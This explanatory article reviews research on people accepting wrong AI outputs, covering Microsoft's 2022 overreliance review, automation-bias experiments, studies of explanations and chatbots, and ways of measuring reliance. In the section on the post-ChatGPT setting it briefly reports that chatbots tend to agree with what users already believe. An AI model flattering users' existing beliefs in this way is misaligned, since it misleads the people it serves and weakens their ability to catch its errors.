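# Overreliance on AI: Microsoft's 2022 review of why users accept wrong AI outputs

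## The 2022 review and the automation research behind it

Overreliance on AI means accepting wrong output from an AI system. In a 2025 case, law firms filed a brief with incorrect legal citations from an AI tool. Any of the lawyers could have looked the citations up, but none did. According to eDiscovery Today's *Automation Bias* (2025), the firms did not get the order on evidence they had asked for, and they had to pay $31,100 of the other side's legal fees and tell their own client what had happened.

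*Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) defines overreliance as occurring "when users start accepting incorrect AI outputs". Microsoft published the review on 21 June 2022 as technical report MSR-TR-2022-12. It was produced within Aether (AI Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), the company's research and advisory body on AI ethics, where Mihaela Vorvoreanu, a former professor of user experience design, leads user research. She and Samir Passi drew on about 60 papers from several fields. They treated "appropriate reliance", accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, as a goal of system design, which makes the review most relevant to people who build AI products.

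The definition covers only what the user does with a wrong output, not whether the user had good reason to accept it. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024) restated the definition and added a cause, which is that users overestimate the system or underestimate themselves. That seems too narrow, since a tired user with an accurate opinion of both can still accept a mistake. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a later guide for product teams, widened the definition to include incomplete outputs.

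In her 2024 talk *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, Vorvoreanu said the review divides its material into the antecedents of overreliance (conditions that make it more likely), its mechanisms (the ways it then comes about), its consequences, and mitigations that looked promising in the literature. She warned that many of these mitigations can backfire and increase overreliance.

### Why the authors thought it mattered

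Policymakers and practitioners were calling for human oversight of AI, which "Overreliance on AI" says makes users "the last line of defense against AI failures". If users tend to accept wrong outputs, that defence is weaker than the policy assumes.

The arrangement is common. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, gives the example of Axon, the dominant seller of software that drafts police reports with AI. Axon tells police departments to keep the user "in the loop" and to remind officers that they are responsible for the final decisions, which leaves officers to catch the software's mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines three case studies of automation and concludes that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents or errors.

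According to Passi and Vorvoreanu, overreliance makes it hard for people to use a system's strengths and oversee its weaknesses, and the resulting errors can eventually make them lose trust in AI systems. In the 2024 sequel on generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images), Passi and colleagues listed human-AI teams that do worse than either the human or the AI would alone, oversight that fails to catch mistakes, and users who abandon the product. These mostly harm the user and the vendor. Microsoft's summary of the 2022 review does not mention third parties, such as the client whose lawyers filed the bad brief, though the later guide does mention doctors who accept incorrect outputs.

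### Watching a machine

Researchers who studied cockpits and control rooms had been working on the same problem long before anyone called it overreliance on AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people are ill-suited to monitoring. She wrote mainly about process plants, where engineers had automated normal running and left an operator to step in when something went wrong. Designers often automated because they thought operators unreliable, yet they left those operators the tasks nobody had worked out how to automate.

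Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who only monitor also lose the fine timing that manual control needs, and they have to take over just when the process is behaving strangely. Operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do that.

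Bainbridge also saw a problem that better attention would not solve. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what basis the operator has for judging them. She called this "an impossible task". She advised that where people must monitor decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. She also expected the most successful systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice. Some thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited her argument and found that the ironies remained,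 although technology had become faster and more reliable.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse and disuse of automation. "Use" means voluntarily turning automation on or off. "Misuse" means relying on it too much, which shows up as failures of monitoring or biased decisions. "Disuse" means neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. These are frequent when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. If one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, an alarm that catches 99 per cent of faults and goes off wrongly on 1 per cent of normal checks will produce roughly a hundred false alarms for each true one. Operators will sensibly start to ignore it.

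Their fourth term, "abuse", shifts responsibility to designers and managers who automate a function without regard for how this affects human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. On this account, when a person accepts a wrong output, the problem may have started with someone else's decision about what to automate.

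### How often people follow a wrong prompt

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the effect of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. People make a commission error when they act on a machine's wrong advice, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the experiment as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help.

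Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, details what is evidently the same study. Eighty students flew a simple simulator for eight trials of about eight minutes each. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges for readings in the red, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to give a prompt six times and made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted six times.

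| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid (average) | Students without it (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly | 88 | 83.03 handled correctly | 71.85 handled correctly |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 3.92 followed | No directive to follow |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 handled correctly | 83.68 handled correctly |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students who had only their instruments. They also followed 65 per cent of its wrong directives, even though a gauge or map they knew to be accurate showed otherwise. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong directives, and only one followed none.

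People who cite this experiment for its error rates tend to leave out the bottom row, which shows that the aid improved its users' overall performance. With the aid, they handled about eleven more events correctly where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would stop improving overall performance once it failed on roughly one event in five; in the experiment it failed on twelve in a hundred. This calculation treats all events as equally important, which is fair for button presses in a laboratory but obviously not for emergencies such as an engine fire.

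Pilots did no better than the students in a related simulation that Aviation Today reported. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the display showed a false engine fire message. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

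Skitka also tested whether a second person, the usual remedy in a cockpit, would reduce errors. Among 144 students who flew alone or in pairs, the pairs made no fewer errors of either type.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The pilots' answers did not match their actions, and a theory of overreliance has to allow for that. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, did so by separating trust from reliance, which earlier writers had often merged. They treated reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to the risk. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action only as far as circumstances allow. A person may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more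 effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

Trust still strongly influences how much people rely on a system, especially one too complex for them to understand fully. Lee and See called trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

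Calibration in this sense describes only the overall level of trust, and a user can have the right level without knowing which outputs to reject. Lee and See therefore added two properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Specificity is whether the person trusts a particular function or the machine as a whole. Someone who trusts a chatbot to fix grammar but checks its legal citations has specific trust.

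After the simulator study, Skitka asked the students how reliable the aid had been. They estimated that it was about 81 per cent reliable at announcing events and 82 per cent at giving correct directives, when the true figure for each was 94 per cent. By Lee and See's definition, these students distrusted the aid, yet they followed two-thirds of its wrong directives. A survey of how much people trust an AI system is therefore weak evidence of how they will behave when it is wrong.

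Alberdi (2009) and co-authors, who studied computer aids in health care, criticised the word "overreliance" for a similar reason. They argued that it can mislead people about the causes of errors because it suggests that the user relies too heavily on the machine. The favoured response is then to retrain the user or change the procedure, but several different mechanisms can produce the same error, and training does not address all of them. The objection is a good one, though it applies less to a definition like Passi and Vorvoreanu's from 2022, which names only the behaviour, than to the 2024 version, which also explains it.

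### The opposite error

Under-reliance is rejecting an AI output that is right. Its best-known form is algorithm aversion, a term from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their example, a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late shrugs it off, but a driver whose GPS made the same mistake becomes reluctant to use the GPS again.

They tested the idea in five studies with about 2,400 people. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business school students had done, based on their applications. Some first went through 15 practice cases in which they saw a statistical model's forecasts, their own, or both, next to the true results. Others did not see the model's forecasts. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their pay over ten more cases, with a dollar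 for each close forecast. The model forecast better than people did in all five studies, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, including those who had seen it beat the human.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) pointed out that Dietvorst's paper is about what happens after people see an algorithm err, though others cite it as if it showed how often people use algorithms in general. Read that way, the result is consistent with the cockpit studies. Dietvorst's participants saw the true answer after every practice forecast, so they could see each of the model's errors. Skitka describes feedback only for her students' warm-up trials. People may well rely less on a system after errors they notice, and accept the errors they don't. If so, the same person can over-rely and under-rely on the same system, and a remedy that simply makes users more suspicious would reduce overreliance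 but increase underreliance.

### What kind of document the review is

The 2022 review is a narrative synthesis. It summarises other people's findings in prose rather than pooling them statistically as a meta-analysis would, so it describes the problem without estimating its overall size. Researchers still cite it, including in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026).

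The review also comes from a company that sells AI. Its finding that users cannot be relied on to catch AI errors is inconvenient for such a company, which counts somewhat in the review's favour. The framing suits the company better, since Microsoft's summary focuses on minimising the harm from overreliance through better design. A vendor has less reason to ask whether a task should be automated at all, which is the question behind Parasuraman and Riley's "abuse".

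The review appeared five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and much of the research it could draw on dealt with systems that give a discrete recommendation, which is either right or wrong. Chatbot answers are harder to judge. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that they can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that chatbots tend to agree with what the user already believes. Vorvoreanu said in her talk that errors are much more difficult to spot in fluent, grammatical prose. The students in Skitka's study could check every wrong directive against an accurate gauge or map on the screen, whereas a person reading a chatbot's answer usually has to look elsewhere for something to check it against.

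## Why people accept wrong outputs

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a later guide for product teams, lists four user characteristics that raise the risk of overreliance: low AI literacy (knowing little about how AI systems work and fail), lack of expertise in the subject, unfamiliarity with the task, and high overall trust in AI. Microsoft reasonably describes the research behind this list as "emerging".

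Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, according to earlier reviews cited in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025). Someone who knows a subject can sense that an answer is wrong before checking it, while a beginner sees no reason to check. Yet the pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire message were experienced. Romeo and Conti's own review, which covered 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants, counted both professional expertise and AI literacy among the factors that affect automation bias. Knowing about AI doesn't guarantee protection either. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes one in which both AI experts and novices had unwarranted faith in numbers.

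Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Participants who reported more trust in AI were more likely to adopt a wrong answer instead of correcting it, with the odds about four times as high for each standard deviation of extra trust. The odds were less than half as high for each standard deviation of extra fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or need for cognition (a liking for effortful thought). Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, though, so some participants may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

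### First impressions and existing beliefs

A user's trust also depends on what the system gets right or wrong first. Dietvorst's experiments on algorithm aversion did not examine when errors occurred, and *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) noted that few other researchers had done so. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) compared people who saw a system's strengths first with people who saw its weaknesses first. Those who saw the strengths first were more prone to automation bias and made significantly more errors. Those who saw the weaknesses first relied more on themselves and underestimated what the system could do.

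So the group with the more accurate view of the system made more mistakes with it. This is a problem for efforts to cure overreliance by teaching users how good a system is, and it fits Lee and See's point that calibrated trust is not enough. A bad first impression isn't necessarily good, though, because self-reliance helps when the system is weak but does more harm as the system improves. It is also unclear how far the result applies to people who have used chatbots for years and formed their first impression on a much older model.

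Users also check an output less when it agrees with what they already believe. According to Romeo and Conti, this confirmation bias matters most when people are sure of their own judgement and know little about how the AI works. They then rely too much on a model that shares their mistakes and too little on one that could correct them. The AI does not cause an error the user had already made, but its agreement may well make the user surer of it. People also abandon correct answers for wrong ones, which confirmation bias cannot explain.

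### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats overreliance as a choice, whereas earlier researchers had often treated it as a bias built into human thinking. A user can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake, and people weigh the effort against the risk, usually without thinking about it. If that is right, they should accept fewer wrong answers when checking takes less effort or when a correct answer is worth more.

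To test this, Vasconcelos's team asked people which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of turns. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so participants who were shown the path could find the error by checking it against the maze.

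| What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | Without a path, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting reduced it only in hard mazes. |
| Highlighted or written path | 340, half of them from the first experiment | Overreliance was higher with written paths, in both medium and hard mazes. |
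| A highlight that stopped at the wall, or turned blue beyond it | 31 new participants, all with hard mazes | Nobody who saw the blue highlight accepted a wrong answer. |
| Bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 for each correct maze | 114 | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus. |
| How much pay people would give up for the AI's help | 76 | People valued explanations more in harder mazes, and valued easy explanations more than difficult ones. |

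The comparison between written and highlighted paths is the best evidence for the theory. Both contain the same information, and a patient person could find the wall with either, but following a list of turns across a big maze is tedious. People with the written path were no better at rejecting wrong answers than people with no explanation.

The researchers predicted that highlights would also help in medium mazes and that need for cognition would change how much explanations helped in hard ones, but the results supported neither prediction. The zero acceptance rate for wrong suggestions with the blue highlight comes from 15 people who saw three wrong suggestions each. If the true rate were 3 per cent, a sample of that size would still show no accepted errors about one time in four.

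Most of these participants also lost no money by accepting a wrong answer. In the first three experiments, they received a flat $4 regardless of accuracy. In the bonus experiment, the AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes, so checking perfectly would have earned a participant roughly an extra quarter of a cent per maze at the low rate and 12 or 13 cents at the high one. Declining to trace a path through a 50-by-50 maze for a quarter of a cent is not obviously irrational. That supports the cost-benefit account, but it also makes the overreliance rates weak evidence of how people with something real to lose would behave.

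The team tried to hold trust steady by giving participants no feedback during the test and no figure for the AI's accuracy, so the experiments show that the effort of checking matters, but not whether it matters more than trust. Few real tasks have anything that exposes a wrong answer as clearly as a wall in a maze. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few kinds of explanation that are much easier to check than the task is to do.

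### Explanations of the AI's answer

Many researchers had expected explanations to reduce overreliance because users who saw an AI's reasons could tell when those reasons were bad. Early experiments seemed to support this, since people did better with explained advice than alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was much more accurate than the people in all of these experiments, so an explanation could have improved people's results merely by making them agree with the AI more often. In one experiment, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

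Bansal's team chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as its users. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI's explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave a short written argument for the logic questions. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only how confident the AI was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and the losses when it was wrong nearly cancelled out the gains when it was right.

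Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on that study, later proposed a reason in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argued that an explanation helps a decision only as far as it lets the user verify the answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its output. A highlighted word in a review shows what influenced the model, but the user still has to read the review to know whether the output is right. If the explanation for a trivia answer is a sentence from a trusted source that states the answer, the user can verify it from that sentence alone.

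They compared the useful cases to a class of problems in computer science in which finding a solution may take a very long time but checking one is quick. An example is colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can require an enormous search, but checking one only means looking at each connection once. Similarly, the AI can search the maze and the human can trace the path. The check may confirm an answer but be unable to disprove one, because a path through a wall shows that the AI has not justified its answer, but another path to the same exit might exist.

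Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in only five tasks, and in all five the human and the AI together did better than either alone. They did so in just three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did so without explanations. The match between verifiability and success is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known, and five successes are not many. They also present verifiability as a matter of degree, so deciding which explanations qualify takes some judgment.

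The written maze paths let people verify the answer but still did not help, which suggests that an explanation helps only when checking it is clearly less work than doing the task. Even then, people may not check. Nobody looked up the citations in the law firms' brief, although they were about as easy to verify as an output can be.

Romeo and Conti similarly concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve decisions. Technical or demanding explanations may reinforce misplaced trust, and so may very simple ones, especially among less experienced professionals with low AI literacy. Their review included only journal articles and left out conference proceedings, where Bansal's and Nourani's papers appeared, so their conclusion is based on partly different studies.

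*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) suggests why results on explanations are so mixed. In the experiment, 200 people classified prices with an AI's advice, and some of them saw which features had influenced each recommendation. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, which had opposing effects on how often people dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The direct effect was fewer of these switches. But participants who found the system more transparent also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both beliefs went with more of these switches. The researchers found no comparable effects on switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

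If explanations generally work in both directions at once, small differences between tasks could determine which effect is stronger. But the split is less certain than it sounds, because the experimenters controlled who saw explanations but could only measure how much each person trusted the AI or held it responsible. Something else about those people might explain why they switched.

### Answers from a chatbot

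Chatbots often give reasons for their answers in confident prose. Shaw and Nave call the result "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of thinking for oneself. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over part of a task, as with a calculator. In their theory, AI is a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that this third system now influences decisions as much as the other two, but their three experiments with one kind of puzzle can't establish that.

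In the experiments, 1,372 participants worked on puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Participants could choose to consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one.

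In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was not. They were also more confident than the unaided group (77 per cent against 65), although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they saw more wrong answers.

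The figure people quote from this work is 73.2 per cent, the share of wrong chatbot answers that participants adopted across all three experiments. It covers only the cases where they chose to open the chatbot. Participants opened it on about half the puzzles, so they adopted roughly four in ten of the wrong answers available to them. Many of them would have gone wrong anyway, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that the puzzle invites, and unaided people missed more than half of the puzzles. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave also count every adopted error as surrender, but a person can think hard and still be fooled.

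In the third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become more discerning and not just more suspicious. In the pooled data, money and feedback together lowered the rate of surrender to 57.9 per cent. Shaw and Nave did not test the two separately, so either could account for most of the effect.

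Participants had to give an answer to those puzzles, but outside the laboratory people can often say that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects that choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They picked these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

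In one experiment, people without AI answered "I don't know" or the equivalent 44 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people who could ask the AI. When the researchers displayed the AI's answer automatically, the share fell from 35 to 1 per cent. Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, unpaid participants without AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right, and those with it got 9.2 per cent. The AI group attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some people must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose with AI from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

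Marcoccia and colleagues also tried paying participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know". Participants who could choose whether to ask the AI asked it less often when paid this way. Accuracy with AI improved in all three experiments, rising from 7 to 14 per cent in the last. But only 2 to 8 per cent of answers with AI were "I don't know", against 21 to 41 per cent without it. At the last experiment's rates, people who saw the AI's answers lost about 6.5 cents per question on average and those without AI lost less than one cent, although anyone could have avoided all losses by answering "I don't know" every time.

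These results do not show how often AI misleads people, because the researchers chose questions to make the AI fail. Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often answered the same questions correctly, except the one about Monica's car. Participants who deferred to the AI may have been following a habit that works well elsewhere. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the advice is usually correct.

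It is also unproven that fluency is the cause, since neither team compared fluent answers with clumsy ones or gave a control group the same wrong answers from a person. Marcoccia and colleagues list several possibilities they could not separate: people may trust the AI, having an answer available may make it feel easier to commit, or fluent prose may suppress the doubt that would normally make someone pause. The effort of checking is a plausible explanation for the film questions, since the surest check is to find the film and watch it. It is less plausible for the puzzles. Anyone can test the bat-and-ball answer by adding 10 cents to $1.10 and getting $1.20, but someone who thinks 10 cents is obviously right has no reason to do the sum.

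## How overreliance is measured, and how well people check AI output

Researchers can measure overreliance by counting how often users accept wrong AI outputs. They record whether each output was right and whether the user accepted it, which gives four possible results.

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
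| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that users accept. The agreement rate is the share of all decisions that match the AI's output. It is easy to collect because it doesn't require knowing the right answers, but that also means it can't distinguish good judgement from blind acceptance.

Some researchers ask people for an answer before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. They can then calculate the switch rate, which according to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates there is weight of advice, for which Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, give this formula:

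weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If someone first values a house at $200,000 and changes that to $225,000 after seeing an AI's estimate of $300,000, they have moved a quarter of the way to the AI's figure, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Like the switch rate, the weight measures how much the advice influenced someone's answer, whether or not they should have changed it.

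Researchers have not settled on definitions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, 13 of which measured overreliance. The formula in their appendix counts only right first answers that the user changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements. Someone who was wrong from the start and agreed with a wrong AI does not appear in it at all. Two studies can therefore report very different overreliance rates for the same behaviour. (The same appendix prints the weight-of-advice fraction upside down, so it is not a safe place to copy formulas from.)

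### Separating influence from agreement

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, objected to measures based on plain agreement because an AI often just confirms what the user already thought. They also saw an ethical difference between a person whom wrong advice leads into an error and a person who would have made the error anyway. Their measure leaves out every case in which the user's first answer matched the AI's. It consists of two ratios:

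- Relative AI reliance = times the user switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / times the user started wrong and the AI was right
- Relative self-reliance = times the user kept a right answer against wrong advice / times the user started right and the AI was wrong

A perfect user would score 1 on both measures. Schemmer's team did not expect anyone to achieve this, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could learn.

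In their 2024 summary for Microsoft, Passi and colleagues simplified the measure. They calculate reliance on the AI as the percentage of right outputs that users agree with, and self-reliance as the percentage of wrong outputs that users disagree with. This includes the cases that Schemmer's team had left out, so the two versions can differ widely. Suppose the AI is right on 100 questions, and a user starts out right on 70 of them, keeps those answers, and switches to the AI's answer on 9 of the other 30. Microsoft's version gives 79 per cent, while relative AI reliance is 30 per cent. Passi and colleagues also describe the result as a single value, although the original measure is a pair.

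Schemmer's team tried the measure on 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were real or fake. The AI was normally about 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
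| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 28.1 per cent of the time, which is a self-reliance of 71.9 per cent, and gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one 29.6 per cent of the time. They would have scored about the same by switching at random in three disagreements out of ten, so Schemmer and colleagues seem too generous in taking the 71.9 per cent as a sign that people could often tell when the advice was wrong. The group with highlighted words was a little better at telling right advice from wrong, switching 38.9 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 30.5 per cent when it was wrong.

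A combined score can rise even when people get no better at overriding wrong advice, which is a good reason to keep the two ratios separate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people correctly overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 per cent) than without them (40.0 per cent).

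### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Questionnaires are much easier to run than behavioural measures, and most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some kind of self-report alongside behavioural measures. But people's answers predict their behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' scores on a questionnaire about trust and willingness to rely on the AI with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less.

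That correlation concerns only how often people follow advice, and a questionnaire is an even weaker measure of whether they follow the right advice. In Schemmer's experiment, average trust was nearly the same with highlighted words (4.40 out of 7) as without them (4.45), but people with highlights accepted right advice more often.

### A better AI can have a higher overreliance rate

The overreliance rate has a less obvious weakness, which an invented example can show. A user answers 100 two-choice questions with the help of an AI, first with AI A and then with the more accurate AI B. Rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one, so a user who rejects a wrong answer always gets the question right.

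| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's right answers | 80 | 95 |
| Right answers the user accepts | 76 | 93 |
| Right answers the user rejects | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong answers the user accepts | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong answers the user rejects | 8 | 1 |
| Overreliance rate | 12/20 = 60% | 4/5 = 80% |
| User's final accuracy | 84% | 94% |

With AI B, the overreliance rate rises from 60 to 80 per cent, while the number of errors the user accepts falls from 12 to 4. The rate rises because the AI makes far fewer errors and the user catches a smaller share of them. A company that judged its products by overreliance rate alone would prefer AI A, even though users get ten more questions wrong with it.

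The user's checking raised accuracy by four points with AI A, but it lowers accuracy by one point with AI B, because the user corrects one wrong answer and changes two right answers to wrong ones.

This isn't because the user has become a worse judge. If an AI is right with probability p, and the user rejects a share d of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, then:

final accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

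The user improves on the AI only if d/f is greater than p/(1 − p), where d is the share of wrong answers the user rejects, f is the share of right answers the user rejects, and p is the share of answers the AI gets right. With AI A, the user rejects 40 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones, so d/f is 8, and it has to be more than 4. With AI B, d/f is higher, about 9.5, but it has to be more than 19. For an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, it would have to be more than 99.

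The condition assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful and that a user who rejects an answer replaces it with another. A doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a scan can order another test, in which case a false alarm wastes only time. Even a poor ratio may be acceptable when a missed error could kill someone. With more than two possible answers, however, a user who correctly rejects the AI's answer can still pick another wrong one.

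### Is accepting a wrong answer always a mistake?

Fok and Weld argued that researchers measure the wrong thing when they judge each acceptance by whether the output turned out to be right, an approach they called outcome-graded reliance. They proposed strategy-graded reliance instead, which treats reliance as appropriate when the user accepts the AI's answer if the AI can be expected to do better than the user, and rejects it otherwise. For example, if a person is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI 99.999 per cent, the person should take the AI's answer when unsure. Researchers using the outcome-graded definition would count that as a mistake on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

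In another of their examples, two loan applicants have identical details and the AI makes the same prediction about both, but one repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the AI was appropriate for one applicant and not for the other, though nobody could have told them apart.

If a user of AI B can't tell which answers are wrong, the best strategy is to accept all 100. Under the strategy definition, that is entirely appropriate reliance, even though the overreliance rate is 100 per cent. The definition correctly describes what a sensible person should do, but it makes overreliance harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate how well the person and the AI would each do. Under this definition, a user who could easily have checked but didn't is also not overrelying, unless the estimates account for what a quick check would have found. The lawyers who filed an AI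 tool's false citations, for example, could have argued that the tool was usually right.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related contradiction. In several studies, human-AI teams did better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, which makes it look as though people relied on the AI too little. Yet most of the loss in those studies came from people accepting wrong answers, which the usual definition calls overreliance.

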